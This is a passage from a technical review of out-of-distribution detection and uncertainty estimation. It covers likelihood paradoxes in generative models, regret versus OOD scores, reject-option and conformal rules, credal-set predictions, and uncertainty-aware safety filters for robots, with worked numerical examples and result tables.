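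Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods of out-of-distribution inputs to the prior, because a single bell curve can leave holes in the latent space. Replacing the bell curve with a mixture distribution lowered the likelihoods of house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10, and of digits for a model trained on clothes.

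Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, start from the fact that the models never generate the images to which they assign such high likelihood. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it can be very high in a region that holds almost no probability. For example, if a model of a single number puts a millionth of its probability into an interval one billionth wide, the density there is 1,000, compared with a peak of 0.4 for a standard normal, but only one sample in a million falls there. They show that this can happen around data confined to a low-dimensional surface. Their detector therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many dimensions the model's distribution has near the input. It matched or beat the best detectors built on the same models.

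A more recent remedy raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs before the model scores them. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) perturbs each image more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This restores the expected order, in which familiar images receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The order stays correct even when the model receives meaningless noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the comparison with the stored images, another form of distance.

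Scores on learned features can reverse too. Gillis and Spadon also tested a method that learns 32 linear combinations of the features that are close to zero for familiar images, and treats large values as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. With a small encoder, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.223, meaning they usually scored as more typical than the familiar photographs. With a better encoder, it rose to 0.792. For the new CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was near chance with both encoders, but it rose by 0.16 to 0.18 when Gillis and Spadon used only the direction of the vector of 32 values and ignored its length.

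### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

Low density also does not distinguish inputs in the tail of the training distribution from inputs that come from a different distribution, and no correction for volume fixes this. The white wines left after matching were in the tail, since only the most unusual white wines lay as far out as the nearest red wines.

In the earlier example, where familiar inputs are centred at 0 and foreign ones at 2, inputs at 3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar data. But an input at 3 is 55 times as probable under the foreign distribution as under the familiar one, while an input at −3 is about 3,000 times less probable. If 1% of all inputs are foreign, an input at 3 still has only a 36% chance of being foreign.

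If a detector treats rare inputs as foreign, it can have a low overall false-alarm rate and still flag everyone in a small group. Suppose the training set contains X-rays from thousands of adults and a few teenagers, and 20 of every 1,000 new X-rays come from teenagers. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar X-rays flags 50 of those 1,000. If the teenagers have the highest uncertainty scores, it flags all 20 of them and about 3% of the adults, even though the model may classify the teenagers well.

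Conversely, the distribution can change without any single input being new. If the same model moves to a clinic where half the patients are teenagers, every X-ray is still of a kind found in its training data. Suppose the two clinics differ only in their proportions of teenagers and adults. The best possible score can then only separate teenagers from adults, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 for telling the clinics apart. An engineer would have to look at many X-rays together to detect the change reliably.

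### Is OOD detection a fair test of epistemic uncertainty?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give two reasons for judging epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects inputs from outside the training data. First, nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty for real data, so it has to be evaluated indirectly, through a practical task. Second, this task penalises a method that treats ambiguity as ignorance, because the method would wrongly flag ambiguous images that resemble the training data.

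Paplhám and colleagues object that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires a different quantity from epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty by regret, the part of a model's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. They give a one-dimensional example, with everything known exactly, in which the true curve oscillates too fast for the model in one region, the labels are noisy in another, and the training data are sparse in a third. The ideal score for regret identifies the region with fast oscillation, while the ideal OOD score identifies the region with sparse data.

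One study compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which gives about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The spread of those labels serves as the true class probabilities, so the regret of each prediction can be calculated. The study ranked the methods by how well their uncertainty identified high regret, and again by how well it detected foreign images. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 for near foreign images and 0.04 for far ones. Chance variation is unlikely to explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93.

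The strength of the disagreement varied. Across a group of data sets from fields such as microscopy, the median correlation was 0.21. For estimating people's ages from photographs, it was 0.64 for near images and 0.47 for far ones. On CIFAR-10H, it also rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 with other measures of error.

Regret is measured on familiar test images, because a picture of a new class has no correct label. The low correlations therefore show that a method good at finding its avoidable errors among familiar images may be poor at detecting foreign ones, but they leave open whether its uncertainty is appropriate on the foreign images.

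The wine experiment fills some of that gap, because the true posterior is known for red wine too. Wizgall and colleagues ranked the methods by how closely their uncertainty followed the true posterior variance across 13 data sets, and compared that ranking with the one on wine. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no relation. Agreement was 0.92 for all the wines and 0.49 for the matched wines.

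The ensemble detected the matched red wines best but was mediocre at estimating the true variance among the white wines. After controlling for distance, its estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with the true variance, compared with 0.76 for SNGP. But SNGP almost entirely missed the rise in variance at the red wines. A single AUROC would not have shown that each method was better at a different task.

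The exact variance also shows that a higher score on this test doesn't always mean a better estimate of uncertainty. It separated the matched wines with an AUROC of 0.643, while the classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954. An uncertainty that scored 0.95 would be excellent at detecting red wine but a poor estimate of what the model doesn't know, because most of the differences between the wines have little effect on how well the white wines determine the prediction. It would suit someone who needs to keep red wine out of the process, but not someone deciding whether to trust a prediction.

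## From uncertainty in the representation to the risk of a wrong classification

A score that rises on unfamiliar inputs can prevent mistakes only if it changes the classifier's output probabilities or someone uses it to decide whether to accept the answer.

### Passing the latent width through the classifier

If an encoder outputs a distribution, the classifier can use all of it instead of only its mean. The engineer draws *S* latent samples for the input, classifies each one and averages the probabilities:

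$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}p(y\mid z_i),\qquad z_i\sim q(z\mid x)$$

With two classes and a linear head, each sample has the logit *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*z* + *b*. If the latent coordinates are independent, with means *μ<sub>j</sub>* and widths *σ<sub>j</sub>*, the logits follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

$$m=\sum_j w_j\mu_j+b,\qquad s^2=\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$$

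The same sigmoid approximation that worked for averaging over a head's weights gives the average probability.

| Mean logit | Standard deviation | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.999996 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.78 |

An image from outside the training data that lands far from the decision boundary may resemble the fourth row. A standard deviation of 2 noticeably lowers the confidence when the mean is 2, but makes no practical difference when the mean is 20. The standard deviation therefore helps only if it grows with the mean.

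For uncertainty in the representation to affect the classification, the head must also use the uncertain coordinates. If two coordinates have weights of 2 and 0 and widths of 0.1 and 5, the average latent width is 2.55, but the logit's standard deviation is only 0.2. This is the right result if the second coordinate describes something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the lettering in the corner of an X-ray, but an alarm based on the average width would still go off.

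Catoni and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the whole chain from uncertainty in the representation to the risk of a wrong classification. They trained one small classifier on the latents of a standard VAE and another on those of the EA-VAE, whose latent distributions widen more readily on unusual images. They kept both encoders fixed and gave the classifiers new random samples from the latent distributions in each of 1,000 passes through the training data.

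For digits blended from two classes, the total entropy of the predictions over the intermediate blends was higher with the EA-VAE (*p* < 10<sup>−15</sup>). Its classifier also gave higher entropy for chest X-rays and for shuffled digits.

This is probably because samples from a latent distribution close to the prior fall in the regions of different digits. If they fell evenly into all ten regions, the average predicted probability would be 10% for each digit and the entropy would reach its maximum of 2.30 nats. A narrow distribution inside the region for 8s gives an entropy near zero, whatever the image shows.

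The experiment shows that a better latent width can affect the final prediction, but Catoni and colleagues compared only entropies, so we don't know from it whether the classifier makes fewer mistakes. A classifier that was less certain about every image, including ordinary digits, would have passed the same test. An engineer would also need to know how many errors a threshold on the entropy catches, how many correct answers it discards, and the consequences of each.

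### When declining is cheaper than answering

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, because a person then has to examine the input. If the classifier answers with class *k*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*, which is also its expected cost. The most probable class has the lowest expected cost, so declining is cheaper when

$$1-\max_k p_k(x)>c$$

This is Chow's rule. If declining costs 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

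When some mistakes are worse than others, a classifier should minimize expected loss rather than the probability of error. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10, a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, and the probability of disease is 15%. The expected loss is 1.5 for answering "healthy" and 0.85 for answering "disease". "Disease" is therefore the better answer even though it is less probable, and the classifier should decline to answer if a radiologist's review has a loss below 0.85. Entropy is not enough to make these decisions because it does not take the losses into account.

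*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that ranking inputs by expected cost is optimal under three formulations of the problem if the class probabilities are correct. Those probabilities are often wrong for unfamiliar inputs, and some inputs, such as a picture of a knee, belong to none of the classes.

A classifier trained only on known classes assumes that every input belongs to one of them when it estimates their probabilities. Suppose an image has a 95% chance of showing a new class, a 4% chance of showing class A and a 1% chance of showing class B. Given that it shows A or B, the probability of A is 80%. A second image certainly shows A or B, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. Chow's rule would decline the second image before the first because 55% is lower than 80%, although the first image almost certainly shows a new class.

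### Combining the chance of error with familiarity

The solution that Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive takes both problems into account. Let *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> be the densities of familiar and foreign inputs. Misclassifying a familiar input costs *a*, answering a foreign one costs *b*, and declining a familiar one costs *c*, with *b* adjusted for how common foreign inputs are. At a given input *x*, answering contributes

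$$a\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\big(1-\max_k p_k(x)\big)+b\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

to the average cost, and declining contributes *c p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*). Dividing both by *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) shows that the classifier should decline when

$$a\big(1-\max_k p_k(x)\big)+b\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}>c$$

With *b* = 0 the combined rule is Chow's rule, and with *a* = 0 it is the ideal OOD detector, which uses only the density ratio. The table uses *a* = 6, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, so the classifier declines to label an input whenever the total exceeds 1.

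| Image | Chance of error | Density ratio | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear chest X-ray | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | Answer |
| Badly blurred chest X-ray | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.55 | Decline |
| Knee | 0.01 | 5 | 15.06 | Decline |
| Slightly blurred X-ray from a new scanner | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.17 | Decline |

Chow's rule would accept the knee image, and the density-ratio rule would accept the badly blurred chest image. Either rule alone would accept the last image, because its chance of error contributes only 0.72 and its density ratio only 0.45.

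In practice, neither the chance of error nor the density ratio is known exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues use the largest class probability to estimate the first and an existing OOD score in place of the second. They prove that the errors in these two estimates limit how far the resulting rule's loss can exceed that of the ideal rule. An earlier method, SIRC, multiplies two such scores instead of adding them, which in general does not give the ideal rule.

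### Risk and coverage

Researchers compare such methods by plotting a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. The curve shows how the risk changes as the classifier declines more inputs, starting with those it is least sure about.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten images from most to least certain and gets the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong. If it answers only the first four, its risk is zero. The risk is 20% for the first five, 14% for the first seven and 30% for all ten. The average risk over the ten coverage levels is 12.8%. A perfect ranking would put all three mistakes last and lower the average to 6.5%. Choosing at random which images to decline would leave the expected risk at 30% at every coverage level.

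This average, the area under the curve, depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty. A second classifier that makes only one mistake, on its fifth most certain image, averages 8.5%. This is lower, and so better, than the first classifier's average, even though the second classifier is more certain of its mistake than of five of its nine correct answers. The first classifier's uncertainty has an AUROC of 0.81, and the second's has an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than chance. The area is therefore useful for choosing which classifier to use, but the quality of their uncertainty should be compared by AUROC.

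Narasimhan and colleagues extend the curve to foreign inputs by counting a failure whenever the classifier answers on a foreign image. They weight these failures by 0.75 and errors on familiar images by 0.25, and half of their test images are foreign. The table shows some of the areas under the curve; lower is better. The combined rule uses one of two OOD scores computed from the features, either their total size (the L1 norm) or a residual that measures the part of the features outside the main directions of the familiar data.

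| Familiar data | Foreign data | Largest probability | SIRC, residual | Combined rule, size | Combined rule, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.241 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet | Places | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet | Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

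These results are direct evidence that information in the representation can lower a classifier's risk. With the residual as its OOD score, the combined rule beat confidence alone on five of the eight foreign collections tested with ImageNet. But it did worse than confidence alone on ImageNet-O, and much worse on textures with CIFAR-100. Even an ideal formula does harm if the OOD score is a poor substitute for the density ratio, and the engineer has to choose the score before knowing which foreign images will appear.

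A third version estimates the ratio by training on unlabelled images collected in use, a mixture of familiar and foreign ones. This version often did best when the foreign images in the mixture came from the same collection as those in the test, even if only 10% of the mixture was foreign. For textures, it reduced the area from 0.402 to 0.218. When the foreign images in the mixture and the test came from different collections, the versions trained only on familiar images often did better.

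### When foreign inputs are rare

Half of the images in these tests were foreign, but in most applications the share is much smaller. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the familiar inputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 90 | 10 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the detector's 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. If one input in a thousand were foreign, under 2% of the alarms would be right. AUROC would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common foreign inputs are. With the original 585 alarms, reviewers check 6.5 inputs for each foreign one they find, so the detector is still worth using if missing a foreign input would be worse than doing 6.5 reviews.

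The effect on the error rate depends on which familiar inputs the detector flags. Suppose the classifier gets 4% of the familiar inputs wrong, which is 396 errors, and every answer to a foreign input also counts as an error. Without the detector, the error rate is 5.0%. If the 495 false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, they include about 20 of the 396 errors, and the error rate on the accepted inputs is 4.1%. If they include 200 of the errors, that rate falls to 2.2%, although the detector is no better at finding foreign inputs.

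Ordinary tests of OOD detection count those 200 alarms as false. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that standard detectors tend to flag familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so these tests can understate how useful the detectors are.

According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), four fields study how to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines, and most of them ignore the majority of the relevant causes. The paper argues that in most applications it is unrealistic to assume that failures come only from new classes and never from changes that preserve the label, such as blur. In the example above, a perfect OOD detector would still leave 396 of the 496 errors.

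### What conformal prediction guarantees

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction does so with a statistical guarantee. The engineer sets aside *n* familiar inputs that played no part in training, computes a score for each, and uses as the threshold the score with rank

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest. A new input's score then stays at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − *α*.

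With 99 inputs and *α* = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of taking one of the first 95. This argument requires only that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. It holds even if the model is poor or the scores are not normally distributed.

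If the score measures uncertainty, the guarantee limits false alarms. The method can also produce a set of possible classes for each input. The score is then 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 30%, so with probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, it would contain the first two classes. On average, the set includes the correct class for at least 95% of new inputs.

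The guarantee fails when the data shift, because a new input's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for 95% is about 1.64. If a new scanner raises every score by 1, only 74% of the inputs stay below the threshold. Collecting new calibration data from that scanner would restore the guarantee. No set can include the right answer for an image of a knee, however, if that answer is not among the model's classes. If the model labels the knee "lung disease" with 99% probability, the set contains only that class and looks precise even though it is wrong.

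The 95% is an average, like a detector's overall false-alarm rate, so the sets could still leave out the correct answer for every patient in a small group, such as the teenagers.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use conformal prediction to set the threshold for an OOD alarm on a robot. They state that the guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar situations it misses. Successive moments in a robot's movement are not exchangeable because they depend on one another, so Seo et al. calibrate on whole movements.

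### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

Even a perfect OOD detector can raise unnecessary alarms. If a robot was trained in buildings with white ceilings, the detector will flag a black ceiling, although the colour doesn't affect whether the robot hits a wall. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) give this example in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They wanted a robot car to respond only to differences that affect its task.

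When the car receives a new image, a VAE trained on images from familiar surroundings decodes several latent samples for it into images that resemble the training data. A separate network predicts from each of these images when the car will collide. The predictions agree if the reconstructions differ only in the colour of the floor, but diverge if only some of them show an obstacle. The car requests help from a person when the average predicted time to a collision, minus a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation, falls below two seconds.

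McAllister and colleagues trained the method on images from a real car in one building and tested it on 29,138 images from another. They assumed that the car never crashes when it gets help. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drives itself 50% or 90% of the time. Image likelihood flags any unfamiliar image, and the ensemble consists of collision predictors trained on resampled data.

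| Basis for asking for help | 50% autonomy | 90% autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Image likelihood | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| One collision predictor with the VAE | 87.5% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with the VAE | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Image likelihood was worse than guessing, since a car that asked for help at random half of the time would avert roughly half of the crashes. Adding image likelihood to the single predictor's rule reduced the share of crashes averted from 85.3% to 81.3% at 50% autonomy. Most of the success came from predicting collisions directly. Sampling from the VAE helped a little when the car asked for help often, but made no real difference or slightly hurt when the car rarely asked.

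The method also depends on the encoder giving a broad distribution to an obstacle absent from its training data. In a simulation with unfamiliar traffic cones, the uncertainty rose when a cone was visible. But the standard VAE of Catoni and colleagues turned unfamiliar images into digits without widening its latent distributions. If an encoder did the same with an obstacle and the decoder consistently drew an empty floor, the collision predictor's input would contain no evidence of danger. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images and that their method offers no guarantee.

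### Predicting cautiously when evidence is thin

A classifier can also respond to unfamiliar inputs by making less extreme predictions. Löhr and colleagues do this with credal sets, which contain all the probability distributions that remain plausible given the data. Each training example counts as evidence for its class, with a weight that falls from 1 towards 0 as its features get further from those of the new input. If *e*(*x*) is the total weight and *p̂* holds each class's share of it, the credal set contains every distribution *p* with

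$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}$$

where *α* sets how plausible a distribution must be. Little evidence nearby makes the right-hand side large and the set wide. For example, suppose that 2% of the evidence near an X-ray favours disease and that *α* is 0.95, the value they used for OOD detection. With a total weight of 100, the highest plausible probability of disease is 2.5%. It rises to 10% with a weight of 1, and to 46% with a weight of 0.1.

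The classifier then has to turn the set into one prediction. Löhr and colleagues aim for a low conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst losses, for example the worst 5%. If 99 decisions each cost 1 and one costs 101, the mean cost is 2, but the average over the worst five is 21. Their rule chooses the prediction *p* that solves

$$\min_p\;\max_{q\in Q_x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\max(0,\ \ell(p,y)-v)\big]$$

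where *Q<sub>x</sub>* is the credal set, *ℓ* is the loss, and *v* is a threshold below which losses don't count. They choose *v* using held-out data.

To see why this leads to caution, suppose that the set contains only one distribution, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, that *ℓ* is the logarithmic loss and that *v* is 0.5. The prediction can lower the first probability to 61% before the loss for that class exceeds 0.5, so the rule predicts 61% and 39%. If the second class is correct, the loss is then 0.93 instead of 1.61.

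With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, using the width of the sets to detect unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of 0.931 for CIFAR-100 and 0.980 for house numbers. The best of the six other credal methods reached 0.918 and 0.972. As images of blood cells became more corrupted and accuracy fell, the new sets grew substantially, while the other methods' sets barely grew.

Löhr and colleagues tested the complete method on tissue images with five levels of corruption. At every level, its average over the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses was equal to or lower than that of the risk-averse baselines. Its mean loss was slightly higher than theirs on lightly corrupted images and lower on heavily corrupted ones. These losses measure the quality of the predicted probabilities, so they do not directly show whether the classifier gives fewer wrong answers.

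A driving simulation comes closer to a real decision. A planner that learns only from a fixed set of past drives can take a short route or a longer, safe one. The short route crosses three hazardous cells of a grid and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%, and a dataset with five visits to each cell has about a 21% chance of containing no crashes.

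A planner that used the observed crash rates and minimised CVaR took the short route as long as the data contained no crash. The planner with credal sets always avoided that route, because a high crash probability is still plausible after a few safe visits. This result supports the decision rule, but the simulation uses counts for each cell, so it does not test whether learned features can reveal a lack of evidence. Löhr and colleagues say that the method's dependence on the features is a limitation, and they leave open whether credal sets can have guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

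### Robots that avoid what they cannot predict

Seo and colleagues apply similar caution to robots that plan with a world model, a network that encodes camera images into latents and predicts how each action will change them. A safety filter checks a proposed action against these predictions and overrides it if it would lead to a failure. But the predictions can be badly wrong where the training data are sparse. In one test, a simulated car was heading into a region that the training data did not cover, and the model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place.

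The false prediction was an ordinary latent, so a score based only on the predicted latent could miss the problem. Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action, and measure how much the networks disagree. This measure is the counterpart of the mutual information used for classifiers, but it uses a type of entropy that has a simple formula for bell curves. In a test with the simulated car, a filter using this disagreement classified states as safe or unsafe with an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 77% for a filter that used the density of the latent alone.

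Their filter treats any prediction whose disagreement exceeds the conformal threshold as a failure, just like a known accident. It plans ahead, so it can turn the robot away before the robot reaches a situation the model cannot predict. In the car test, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced average accuracy from 94% to 71%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy to 90%.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

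| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third but led to many more interventions. The version in the last row, which does not subtract ambiguity, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty made a practical difference here. A real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower, also toppled the tower less often with the new filter than with one that detected only known failures.

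Other planners penalise unfamiliarity instead of forbidding it. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) penalises plans whose predicted latents a VAE reconstructs poorly. In simulations of a robot arranging cloth, this reduced the average distance to the desired shape from 9.2 to 5.4. Doubling the penalty's weight raised the distance to 6.1, perhaps because the penalty began to outweigh the goal. Each average covers only five scenes, so the best weight is uncertain.

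*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses unfamiliarity in almost the opposite way. The robot prepares for the worst plausible outcome of each action, for example when it slides an egg off a spatula without knowing how oily the surface is. A second network searches for the predicted latent that would lead to the worst outcome. Without limits, this search could choose latents that match no physically possible situation, and the robot would then reject safe actions. Seo and Bajcsy therefore exclude unfamiliar latents from the search as implausible, again using conformal prediction to set the thresholds.

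On a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate with a safety filter from 44% to 13%. When the robot instead used the pessimistic predictions to choose among several proposed actions, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%. The earlier filter treats an unfamiliar prediction as a possible hazard, whereas this one treats it as a model error. This makes the robot less cautious, but it could also exclude a real danger absent from the training data.
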